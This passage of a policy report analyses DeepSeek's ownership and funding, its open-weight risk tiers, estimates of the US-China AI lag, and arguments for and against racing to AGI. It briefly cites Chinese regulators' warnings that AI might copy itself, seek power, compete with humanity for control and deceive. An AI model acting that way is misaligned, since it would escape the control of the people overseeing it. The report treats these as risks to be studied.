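Competition made this independence too expensive. DeepSeek needed money for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Rivals were also hiring its researchers. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026), a newsletter analysis, names three who left for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent. It argues that Liang needed investors largely to establish a valuation, because without one staff can't easily judge what their share options are worth.

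In April 2026 press reports discussed a sale of at least $300 million in shares that would value DeepSeek at $10 billion. By June it had raised about $7.4 billion (51 billion yuan) at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Liang supplied 20 billion yuan of this. According to a source in Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026), he had told investors beforehand that DeepSeek was interested only in work that made its models more intelligent.

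### Money without votes

Most of the June investors put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, and the partnership owns the shares in DeepSeek. These investors have a claim on the gains but no votes, and they must keep their stakes for five years unless DeepSeek lists its shares sooner.

The one exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the Chinese government set up in early 2025. It bought its stake directly, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*.

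Most of the sums in the table come from 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). The table converts them into shares of DeepSeek using the price one fund paid, which was 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of the company, according to a stock-exchange filing reported by AsiaOne. That price values DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan. Other reports value it at nearly 400 billion, which would make the outside investors' shares slightly smaller.

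| Holder after the June round | Paid in June (billion yuan) | Share of the gains | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | Roughly 80% | Nearly all, including the partnership's |
| Tencent | 10 | 2.9% | None |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 | 1.4% | None |
| Six other private investors | 15 | 4.3% | None |
| National AI fund | 1 | 0.3% | Those of its own shares |

Liang's share is an estimate because reports of his stake before the sale range from 84% to nearly 90%. The rest presumably belongs to his partners in the vehicle that holds most of his stake.

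Tencent paid ten times as much as the state fund did but cannot vote. CIW suspects that Tencent and the other companies accepted these terms in return for using DeepSeek's models in their own products, but admits that nobody has published such an agreement.

The state fund once planned to lead the round, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. It is unclear whether Liang persuaded the fund to take less or officials decided they did not need more. If he turned down state money, he had more bargaining power than the two-way split allowed for.

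### Where the 27% comes from

DeepSeek began a second funding round within weeks. It first sought 50 billion yuan and raised about 105.5 billion, or nearly $16 billion, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). State-linked investors were much more prominent this time. The telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. The national AI fund added another 1 billion.

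State investors supplied 27% of the new money, compared with 2% in June, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The article relayed *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* from The Information, whose reporters had obtained details of the round. Company records that became public about three weeks later are consistent with the figure. China Mobile and a CITIC company each supplied around 7.7% of the round, so the other four state investors would have had to provide a total of about 12 billion yuan, which fits the reported range. The state total also depends on which investors count as state investors. The breakdown seems to treat SMIC, a chip maker backed by a state semiconductor fund, as an ordinary industrial investor.

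The 27% is the state's share of the new money, but state investors own only about 5% of the company. They paid about 28 billion yuan for around 4.6% of DeepSeek, and the national fund's June stake added the rest. Liang's share of the gains fell to roughly two-thirds.

Liang's control hardly changed. The new investors' money went into a partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds 17.265% of DeepSeek. It has 31 new partners, none of whom can vote, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). A company 99% owned by Liang cut its share of the partnership from 83.33% to 0.0001%. That company presumably still runs the partnership, because the manager of a limited partnership has control however little it owns.

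China Mobile therefore paid eight times as much as the national AI fund but has no vote. The fund probably bought directly again. DeepSeek's registered capital grew by slightly more than Hangzhou Chengyan's stake accounts for. The difference is 0.16% of the company, almost exactly what 1 billion yuan would buy. If so, the fund has about 0.4% of the votes.

If DeepSeek had $5 trillion to pay out, as the developers in earlier examples did, Liang would receive about $3.3 trillion and state-linked investors about $240 billion. The Chinese state would gain much more by taxing the company than through those investors, since China's standard corporate income tax rate is 25% (15% for approved high-tech companies). The public has no direct claim on any of the money.

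### Plans for a listing

DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's board for technology companies. Reuters reported in September that DeepSeek wanted to begin the process in 2026 but had not decided on a date or an amount (*China's DeepSeek taps CITIC Securities for domestic IPO*, Business Standard, 2026). At the time, CITIC was examining the company's affairs, and the two had not yet signed the formal agreement that comes before an application.

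A listing would release investors from the five-year lock and let DeepSeek pay its staff in shares they could sell. Liang could keep control, because the STAR Market accepts companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes. But the exchange and the securities regulator would have to approve the listing, so officials would have another request from DeepSeek that they could refuse.

### What the state's vote is worth

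The known facts don't support CIW's strong claim that the June deal gave Beijing direct influence over DeepSeek's research plans, licences and foreign business. A shareholder with less than 1% of the votes cannot dismiss Liang or block a decision he supports. Even major changes, such as a merger, require only a two-thirds majority under Chinese company law, and Liang has far more than that.

A direct shareholder can attend shareholder meetings and read the company's minutes and financial reports, whereas an investor in the partnership depends on Liang to pass information on. The fund might also have a veto or a board seat under a separate agreement, like the holders of golden shares in other Chinese companies. DeepSeek has not published the terms, so the fund could have much more influence than its votes alone would give it.

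The state could also overrule DeepSeek without owning any shares, because it can delay the company's model releases, foreign deals and travel. It already had this power when Liang and his partners owned the whole company, so the 2026 investments increased its control less than they seem to.

DeepSeek's need for computers probably gives the state more influence than the fund's vote does. In November 2026 the company capped free users' daily usage because it was short of chips and data centres, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. The largest share of its new money will reportedly go into a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of electricity. A project of that size needs land, power and scarce chips, and officials can speed up or delay all of them.

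The fund's special treatment may also make foreign rivals more suspicious. If an American developer comes to see DeepSeek's success as the Chinese government's success, the developer's enmity in the race model rises, even if the fund never influences DeepSeek's decisions.

### Open weights as benefit sharing

DeepSeek's main contribution to outsiders is its model weights. In January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it. According to Inc. Russia, companies could run R1 on their own computers without sending confidential data to China, and cloud providers could sell access to it independently of DeepSeek.

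Users also gain from low prices. The Decoder calculates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs about one thirty-fifth as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 per unit of text produced. American technology companies have been switching to DeepSeek to cut their AI bills (Hale, 2026, *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek*). In November 2026 the US government was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which could discourage the switch, according to a Reuters report in 鉅亨網's *#DeepSeek 新聞*.

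Open weights have one great advantage over the Windfall Clause as a way to share the gains from AI. Nobody has to enforce anything once the weights are public, because DeepSeek cannot take back the copies. Users also get some control, since they can alter their own copies and neither Liang nor the Chinese government can switch those copies off.

But they get no part of DeepSeek's profits and no say in what it builds next. DeepSeek keeps its researchers, its computers, its unreleased models and the choice of what to publish. According to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Most people therefore benefit only indirectly, when companies with enough computers compete to serve them. Open weights also spread the dangers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that others can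 remove a published model's safeguards and that nobody can contain it after release.

A believable promise to publish an AGI's weights could make a race safer. Suppose DeepSeek leads by 0.2 and its nearest rival has an enmity of 0.5. In the race model, the chance of disaster is then 60%. If the rival expects to receive the weights of DeepSeek's AGI, it might value DeepSeek's safe success at 0.8 instead of 0.5. Its enmity would then be 0.2, and DeepSeek could be completely safe.

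This benefit shrinks if DeepSeek also publishes its models along the way, because the rival can learn from them. If that halves the lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster is 50%, only slightly lower than without the promise.

### Whether an AGI's weights would be public

In July 2026, Liang told investors that open source was an unshakeable principle that applied even to the strongest models, according to Russian retellings in АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026). The wording is second-hand, but Mint also reports that he promised investors to keep developing open-source technology, though users have no legal right to enforce that promise.

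On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that makes the promise conditional. The policy covers the dangers of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek will place each new model in one of three tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
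|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | A safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight models, but below the best closed ones | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the best models anywhere | Committee approval and a written finding that there is a sufficient margin of safety |

The tiers are relative to competitors' models, so a model gets easier to publish as those improve. If DeepSeek built the first AGI, the model would almost certainly be in L3, where the conditions are strictest. The committee may invite outside experts, but it will have at least seven members from DeepSeek's own departments, so Liang can probably get the decision he wants.

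DeepSeek has not said it will close any particular model. But according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), it will decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. It could therefore withhold an AGI's weights as too dangerous and still sell access to the system.

The policy has a good safety case. Nine leading Chinese developers had released 857 models in recent years, and only 3.6% came with published safety test results, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis that *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) cites. But outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had withheld a model for safety or for money.

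DeepSeek's commercial reasons for publishing its models' weights may also weaken. Doing so attracts investors and staff, and it lets other companies serve users DeepSeek doesn't have enough chips to serve. If it had its own large data centre, it would gain more from keeping customers for itself. Some of its investors have already pressed it to find more ways to charge for its products. Alibaba kept the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 model closed in 2026, probably for similar reasons, but published the weights of a later top model.

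The Chinese government could forbid DeepSeek from publishing its work, even if DeepSeek wanted to. So far the government has benefited from openness, which brings Chinese technology into foreign companies and puts pressure on American prices. Openness also supports the government's plans for domestic chips. On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve customers on Huawei's chips, which should help other Chinese developers use those chips too. The Huawei chips still earned only about 37% as much per hour as a competitor's, according to 联合早报's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*.

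In a July 2026 speech, Chinese leader Xi Jinping endorsed open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster expects officials to restrict open models only if the dangers that remain after precautions outweigh the benefits to China. He doubts they would do so out of fear of dissidents, since the state already watches the internet closely. A major cyberattack or proof that a model could help create a new pathogen seems more likely to change officials' minds. Even then, they might settle for stricter safeguards.

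A country that is behind loses little by publishing its models, because the leader already has better ones. But if DeepSeek had the first AGI, publishing it would give the system to American developers with far more chips. The Chinese government would then have a strong reason to forbid publication, even apart from the risk of misuse, and Liang would have no practical way to refuse. The government would have much less reason to forbid it if another developer were about to publish a comparable system.

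## How far China trails, and the argument for keeping ahead

China's leaders have little reason to stop DeepSeek from publishing its models while better American ones exist, so the length of the American lead affects who would get the weights of a Chinese AGI. On one influential argument, the lead also determines how much time American developers can spend on safety. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones, but on a few tests they score almost as well.

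### Seven months, eight months or 3%

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that since 2023, Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match the scores of American models, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Every model at the top of the index in that period was American.

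For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8. But the index is imprecise for a single model. Qwen3-Max's likely range is 140 to 153, so it could have been clearly better than o3 or slightly worse than o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models, concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. This was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, and in April 2026 it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. CAISI compared models using a method for marking exams, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. The method assumes that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + exp(*δ* − *θ*)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty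 succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. But if DeepSeek's model solves a task 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 would lead by less than five percentage points. Two models therefore look much closer on easy tests than on hard ones.

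| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, a mathematics competition | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench, non-public software tasks | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public reasoning puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) | 71% |

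DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months older. But DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included tests that developers could not have trained on. CAISI's figure is therefore more reliable, though CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, and weighting the five fields differently would change the result.

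Other analysts measure the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3% on LiveBench, a public ranking, down from 9% in May 2026 and 15% earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) calls this gap the smallest on record. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had already described the gap as almost completely closed and put the leading American model 2.7% ahead in March.

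A gap of 3% and a lag of eight months can both be right, because a few points near the top of a test may take months to gain. The gap may also have narrowed in the five months between CAISI's test and the release of V4.1 Flash in September. But single releases move the rankings a great deal. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

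In a November forecast, Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. He also cites an Epoch estimate that puts GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August under its new name, Z.ai, six to seven months behind. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a range of three to 12 months in a report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation.

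Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by four months and eight points on one index, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. The two estimates differ because progress comes in jumps, so the lag in months depends on when the last jump happened.

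All these figures compare released models. If American companies keep stronger models private for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger.

American policymakers used to count on the gap as a strategic buffer, according to Business Today (2026). Epoch's evidence suggests it would have been wrong in 2023 to predict either that a Chinese developer would soon take the lead or that chip controls would leave China years behind.

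### Chips, copying and theft

In October 2022 the American government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, and a year later the government restricted those too. In April 2025 it also blocked the H20, a weaker chip made for China, but it reversed that decision within three months, and in December President Donald Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. By November 2026, Ahmed was listing curbs on renting chips among the pressures on Chinese developers. Renting lets a company train a model on chips it could not legally import.

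Chips probably hold Chinese developers back more than anything else. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, points out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cannot use it for AI without enough advanced chips and memory. The shortage also makes it harder to recruit, because researchers have fewer computers to test ideas on. Chinese laboratories also pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

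Robert Lea, who wrote the Bloomberg Intelligence analysis, doubts that the controls will keep working. He argues that Chinese developers are learning to get more out of the hardware they have.

A developer short of chips can compensate through distillation, which means sending a rival's model large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models. The accusation does not establish how much of China's progress came from copying.

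Distillation helps a follower catch up but is much less useful for overtaking, because the follower's model learns from one that already exists. It also requires access to the leader's model, which the leader can deny by keeping its best model private. If the leader slows down, followers have less new material to copy.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, even if the developer never released it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. They place AI companies at level two or three and doubt that any company could reach level four or five within months.

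If a Chinese developer is seven months behind and steals a model that an American company finished three months ago, its lag falls to three months. The developer would still need the skill to improve the model and enough chips to run many copies, so export controls would keep some of their value. But a single theft could quickly shrink a lead that took years and hundreds of billions of dollars to build, and the temptation to steal grows as the leader gets closer to AGI.

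### Amodei's limit on slowing down

In his September 2026 essay on pacing AI development, Dario Amodei argued that developers should slow down enough to make their systems safe, but only as far as competition with China allows. Qian quotes his argument in her reply, and Mint (2026) summarises it in a story from The Wall Street Journal. The argument has five steps.

1. Developers of the most advanced AI need more time for safety than unrestrained competition allows.
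2. Developers in democracies could agree to slow down together, but projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would carry on at full speed.
3. If the democracies slowed down by more than their lead, the Chinese projects would pull ahead, which Amodei thinks would "pose grave danger" to the world.
4. The lead is therefore the most that democracies can afford to spend on slowing down.
5. A bigger lead buys more time, so democracies should keep it "as large as possible", mainly by restricting chips and preventing distillation.

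If China trails by eight months, as CAISI estimates, American developers could stop for eight months or work at half speed for 16 before China caught up. Either way they would gain eight months for safety, since at half speed they would take 16 months to do eight months' work. If the lag is two months, as DeepSeek's own figures imply, they would gain only two. The time available for safety therefore depends on which benchmark results are right.

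The fourth step may set the limit too low or too high. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would last longer than its length in months suggests. But a slowdown that used up the whole lead would leave the two sides level, with no time to spare for precautions on the next model.

In the race model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the follower's enmity, so Amodei's limit corresponds to an enmity of 1. If China minded an American success less than that, the same lead would allow more safety. Export controls may raise China's enmity. Suppose they double the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4, but China sees them as an attack and its enmity rises from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety would then stay at 0.4.

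The argument also depends on American developers slowing down together. Each of the leading companies has American rivals much closer behind than any Chinese one, so a company that fears losing its customers to OpenAI or Google next month can't use an eight-month lead over China to slow down. Amodei also has a commercial interest in chip controls, because they handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, though his argument could still be right.

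### Qian's reply

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard people say that the United States should get further ahead so that it could then slow down more comfortably. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is always "the larger, the better", and that getting ahead first could become a permanent excuse for not controlling the speed of AI development.

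Qian criticizes people for combining six different worries about China. Three are about the inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three are about its results (sales, the popularity of open-weight models, and how widely people use AI). She argues that many of these have little effect on who has the strongest model, and that reports of Chinese success often describe the government's ambitions as achievements.

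Qian argues, for example, that Chinese surveillance helps less in training AI than people often assume. Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and Chinese companies rarely share data with one another, so they train mostly on the same Western web pages as their American rivals. Raw text also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate that the share of computing power OpenAI and Anthropic together use for post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from raw text, would rise from 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026.

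Qian is right that Amodei's fifth step has no stopping point. Democracies cannot keep their lead as large as possible and also use it to slow down, because every month they use shortens it by a month. Some ways of widening the lead, such as having AI do more of American companies' research, would also speed up the development that Amodei wants to slow down.

Her diagnosis of anxiety is a less convincing reason to stop worrying. People can be anxious about something that is also dangerous. The measured lag has been as short as four months, tests of released models may miss a secret advance, and a lag that is harmless now could matter much more once AI does most AI research. A government that used up what it thought was an eight-month lead, then discovered that the lead was only two months, would have made a serious mistake.

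A rule fixed in advance could meet both concerns. For example, American developers and their government might agree on how to measure the lead, keep four months of it in reserve, and use anything beyond that for safety. By CAISI's figure, that would allow a four-month slowdown. If nobody in Washington would accept any minimum lead, even a generous one, that would be strong evidence for Qian's view.

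### The case for racing and the case against it

The main argument for racing is that the winner's values matter. If AGI gives one state the power to dominate all others, an authoritarian winner might use that power to spread censorship and surveillance and make its own rule permanent. Supporters of racing think a liberal democracy would be much less likely to do this.

Deterrence is the other large concern. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless, either by locating its missile submarines or by building an impenetrable missile defence. A country that keeps up in AI has a better chance of preserving its deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports this worry but also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat attempts to neutralise nuclear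 weapons in these ways.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They start with the values a supporter of racing might assign to each outcome, then lower two of them.

| Outcome | Value to one country if supporters of racing are right | Value after the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
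| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

They lower the value of a mutual race because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Solving the technical problem of control would remove only one of them, an AI that pursues the wrong goals. Racing could still lead to a preventive war, deliberate misuse, or a gradual transfer of power to machines, and it would not leave enough time for laws and treaties. It also harms safety research, because if AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before it is replaced.

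A small lead makes racing alone less valuable because it may not give a country much power. A state with AI many generations better than its rival's might dominate that rival, but a state one generation ahead might not. The rival could also steal the model or sabotage the data centre before the lead grew large enough.

In the supporters' column, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. With the revised values, it gains nothing by racing if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, it still does better by racing, which gets it 1 rather than 0. So a country should still race if it doesn't know what its rival will do and assumes it can't influence that choice.

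Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that China would race if the United States did. Racing would then be worth 1.2 to the United States, and holding back would be worth more only if it lowered the chance of China racing to below 60%. The values are meant only to rank the outcomes, but restraint evidently needs to have a large effect on the rival to be the better choice.

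But if a mutual race is worse than losing, holding back is better however likely the rival is to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a mutual race could be worse, since it could end in human extinction. Much of the disagreement is about whether that danger is worse than domination by a rival.

Supporters also reply that a leader can use its lead for safety. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would allow a pause for safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China would not attack first and that the American government would choose to use the lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration has that priority. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

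That warning weakens the argument from values. If the United States won, a particular company would control AGI, and voters do not elect the directors of Meta or SpaceX. The democratic system would have to control the company afterwards, when it might be more powerful than ever.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who oppose racing, would use deterrence differently, with each great power threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but worry about escalation, because a state that could not disable a well-defended data centre by hacking might bomb it. They prefer agreements that each side can verify and enforce.

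### How officials and researchers in China see it

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Mint reports mixed public statements from Chinese leaders. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, but he also listed its dangers, including threats to Communist Party rule and critical infrastructure. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control, then criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security to cover AI, an apparent reference to American chip controls.

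China's government can evidently take the danger of losing control of AI seriously and still distrust an American proposal to deal with it. Its internet regulator describes the danger much as many Western researchers do. The regulator's 2025 safety framework warns that AI might suddenly become more intelligent, copy itself, seek power and compete with humanity for control, and the 2026 version adds that AI is increasingly capable of deception. However, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War strategy to hold China back.

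Some engineers at Chinese laboratories see the risk of AI ending the world as a problem for richer rivals, since their own models are months behind. Qian told the newspaper that American researchers may encounter more dangerous behaviour simply because their models are stronger. If so, concern in China should grow as its models improve, but by then the two sides may have less time to reach an agreement.

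The best evidence that American progress provokes China is its response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws automatically. Chinese officials reacted with alarm and pushed domestic companies to match it, and in August 2026 Z.ai said it had done so. Its co-founder Tang Jie had told staff in July that the company would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself. He also promised billions of dollars for safety, including research into how AI makes decisions. China's response supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that each country's choices affect the other's. But Anthropic provoked it just by releasing a better product, without declaring a race, and this makes it harder for either country to reassure the other.

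### What the argument does to promises at home

In 2025, OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to oppose regulation. In its proposals for the American government's AI plan, which the government later titled *Winning the Race*, OpenAI argued that rules on training with copyrighted material would hurt the country's chances in the race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum document.

OpenAI's argument had some merit, because Chinese developers train on much the same web pages and would not have had to follow an American rule. But making American developers pay for the material would mainly have cost them money, and it is unclear how many months it would have taken off their lead. OpenAI would have benefited from free material even if China had no AI industry.

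Politicians use the same reasoning against much broader restrictions. After Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump wrote that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres, and that the United States was leading and would stay ahead. Amodei treats the lead as time that developers can spend on safety, but Trump wants to protect it from people who would use it that way.

The China argument is most effective against promises that slow a developer down before AGI exists, such as OpenAI's promise to assist a safer project or the commitment to pause that Anthropic gave up when it allowed an exception for close rivals. It is much weaker against promises about what happens afterwards, because a developer can pledge to share a windfall or let a trust appoint directors without giving up chips or researchers, or delaying a model. A developer that wants to drop such a promise because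 of China has to argue that if it kept the promise, investors would refuse the money it needs to compete.

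## A government project or shared ownership

Even if an AI company keeps all its promises, its own government could take control of its AGI. This could happen in the United States too, although people who divided developers into two groups in 2023 mostly saw it as a Chinese problem. An American commission called for a government AGI programme in 2024, and in 2026 the Pentagon barred its contractors from using Anthropic's models in defence work after the company limited what the military could do with them. Other proposals would let foreign investors or states buy part of the first AGI, so that no single government or small group of founders owned it alone.

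### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before anyone else. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work.

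The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating. Suppliers have to fill orders with that rating before all others, so the government could have made a chip maker serve the programme first. The commission did not propose to nationalise the AI companies, which would have kept their boards and shareholders. The government and the companies would have had to agree in the contracts who could use the AGI and who received the profits.

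The commission was criticized for offering very little evidence that China was itself racing to build AGI. The idea still suited the politics of the time. Axios (2025) reported broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, while neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate AI much.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading developer to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use". After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude and told contractors not to use it in defence work. According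 to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive this label, which is more common for foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The first law covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". In August a federal judge in California ruled that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit that description. The judge also called the Pentagon's decision "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

 

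The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision under this law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority considered it manipulation for Anthropic to train Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing restrictions the government disliked, even lawful ones.

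The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and keep contractors from using it to perform defence contracts. It does not let the Pentagon make Anthropic drop its limits, hand over its models or train new ones. Other agencies and private customers can still buy Claude. But the ban's boundary is vague. A contractor may not know whether it covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude, so some may stop using Anthropic's products altogether. According to National Law Review, the court's reasoning could also apply to any software supplier that can update its product or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

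Anthropic survived the exclusion easily, and the court noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since then. A developer that depended on government contracts might have given in. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because OpenAI was willing to sign a deal. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models, or look for a way to compel a company directly.

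On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

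### A voluntary accord and a task force

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals ruling, Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

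The accord gives the government no power to compel anything. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing models. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which may expose them to antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed such claims, accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

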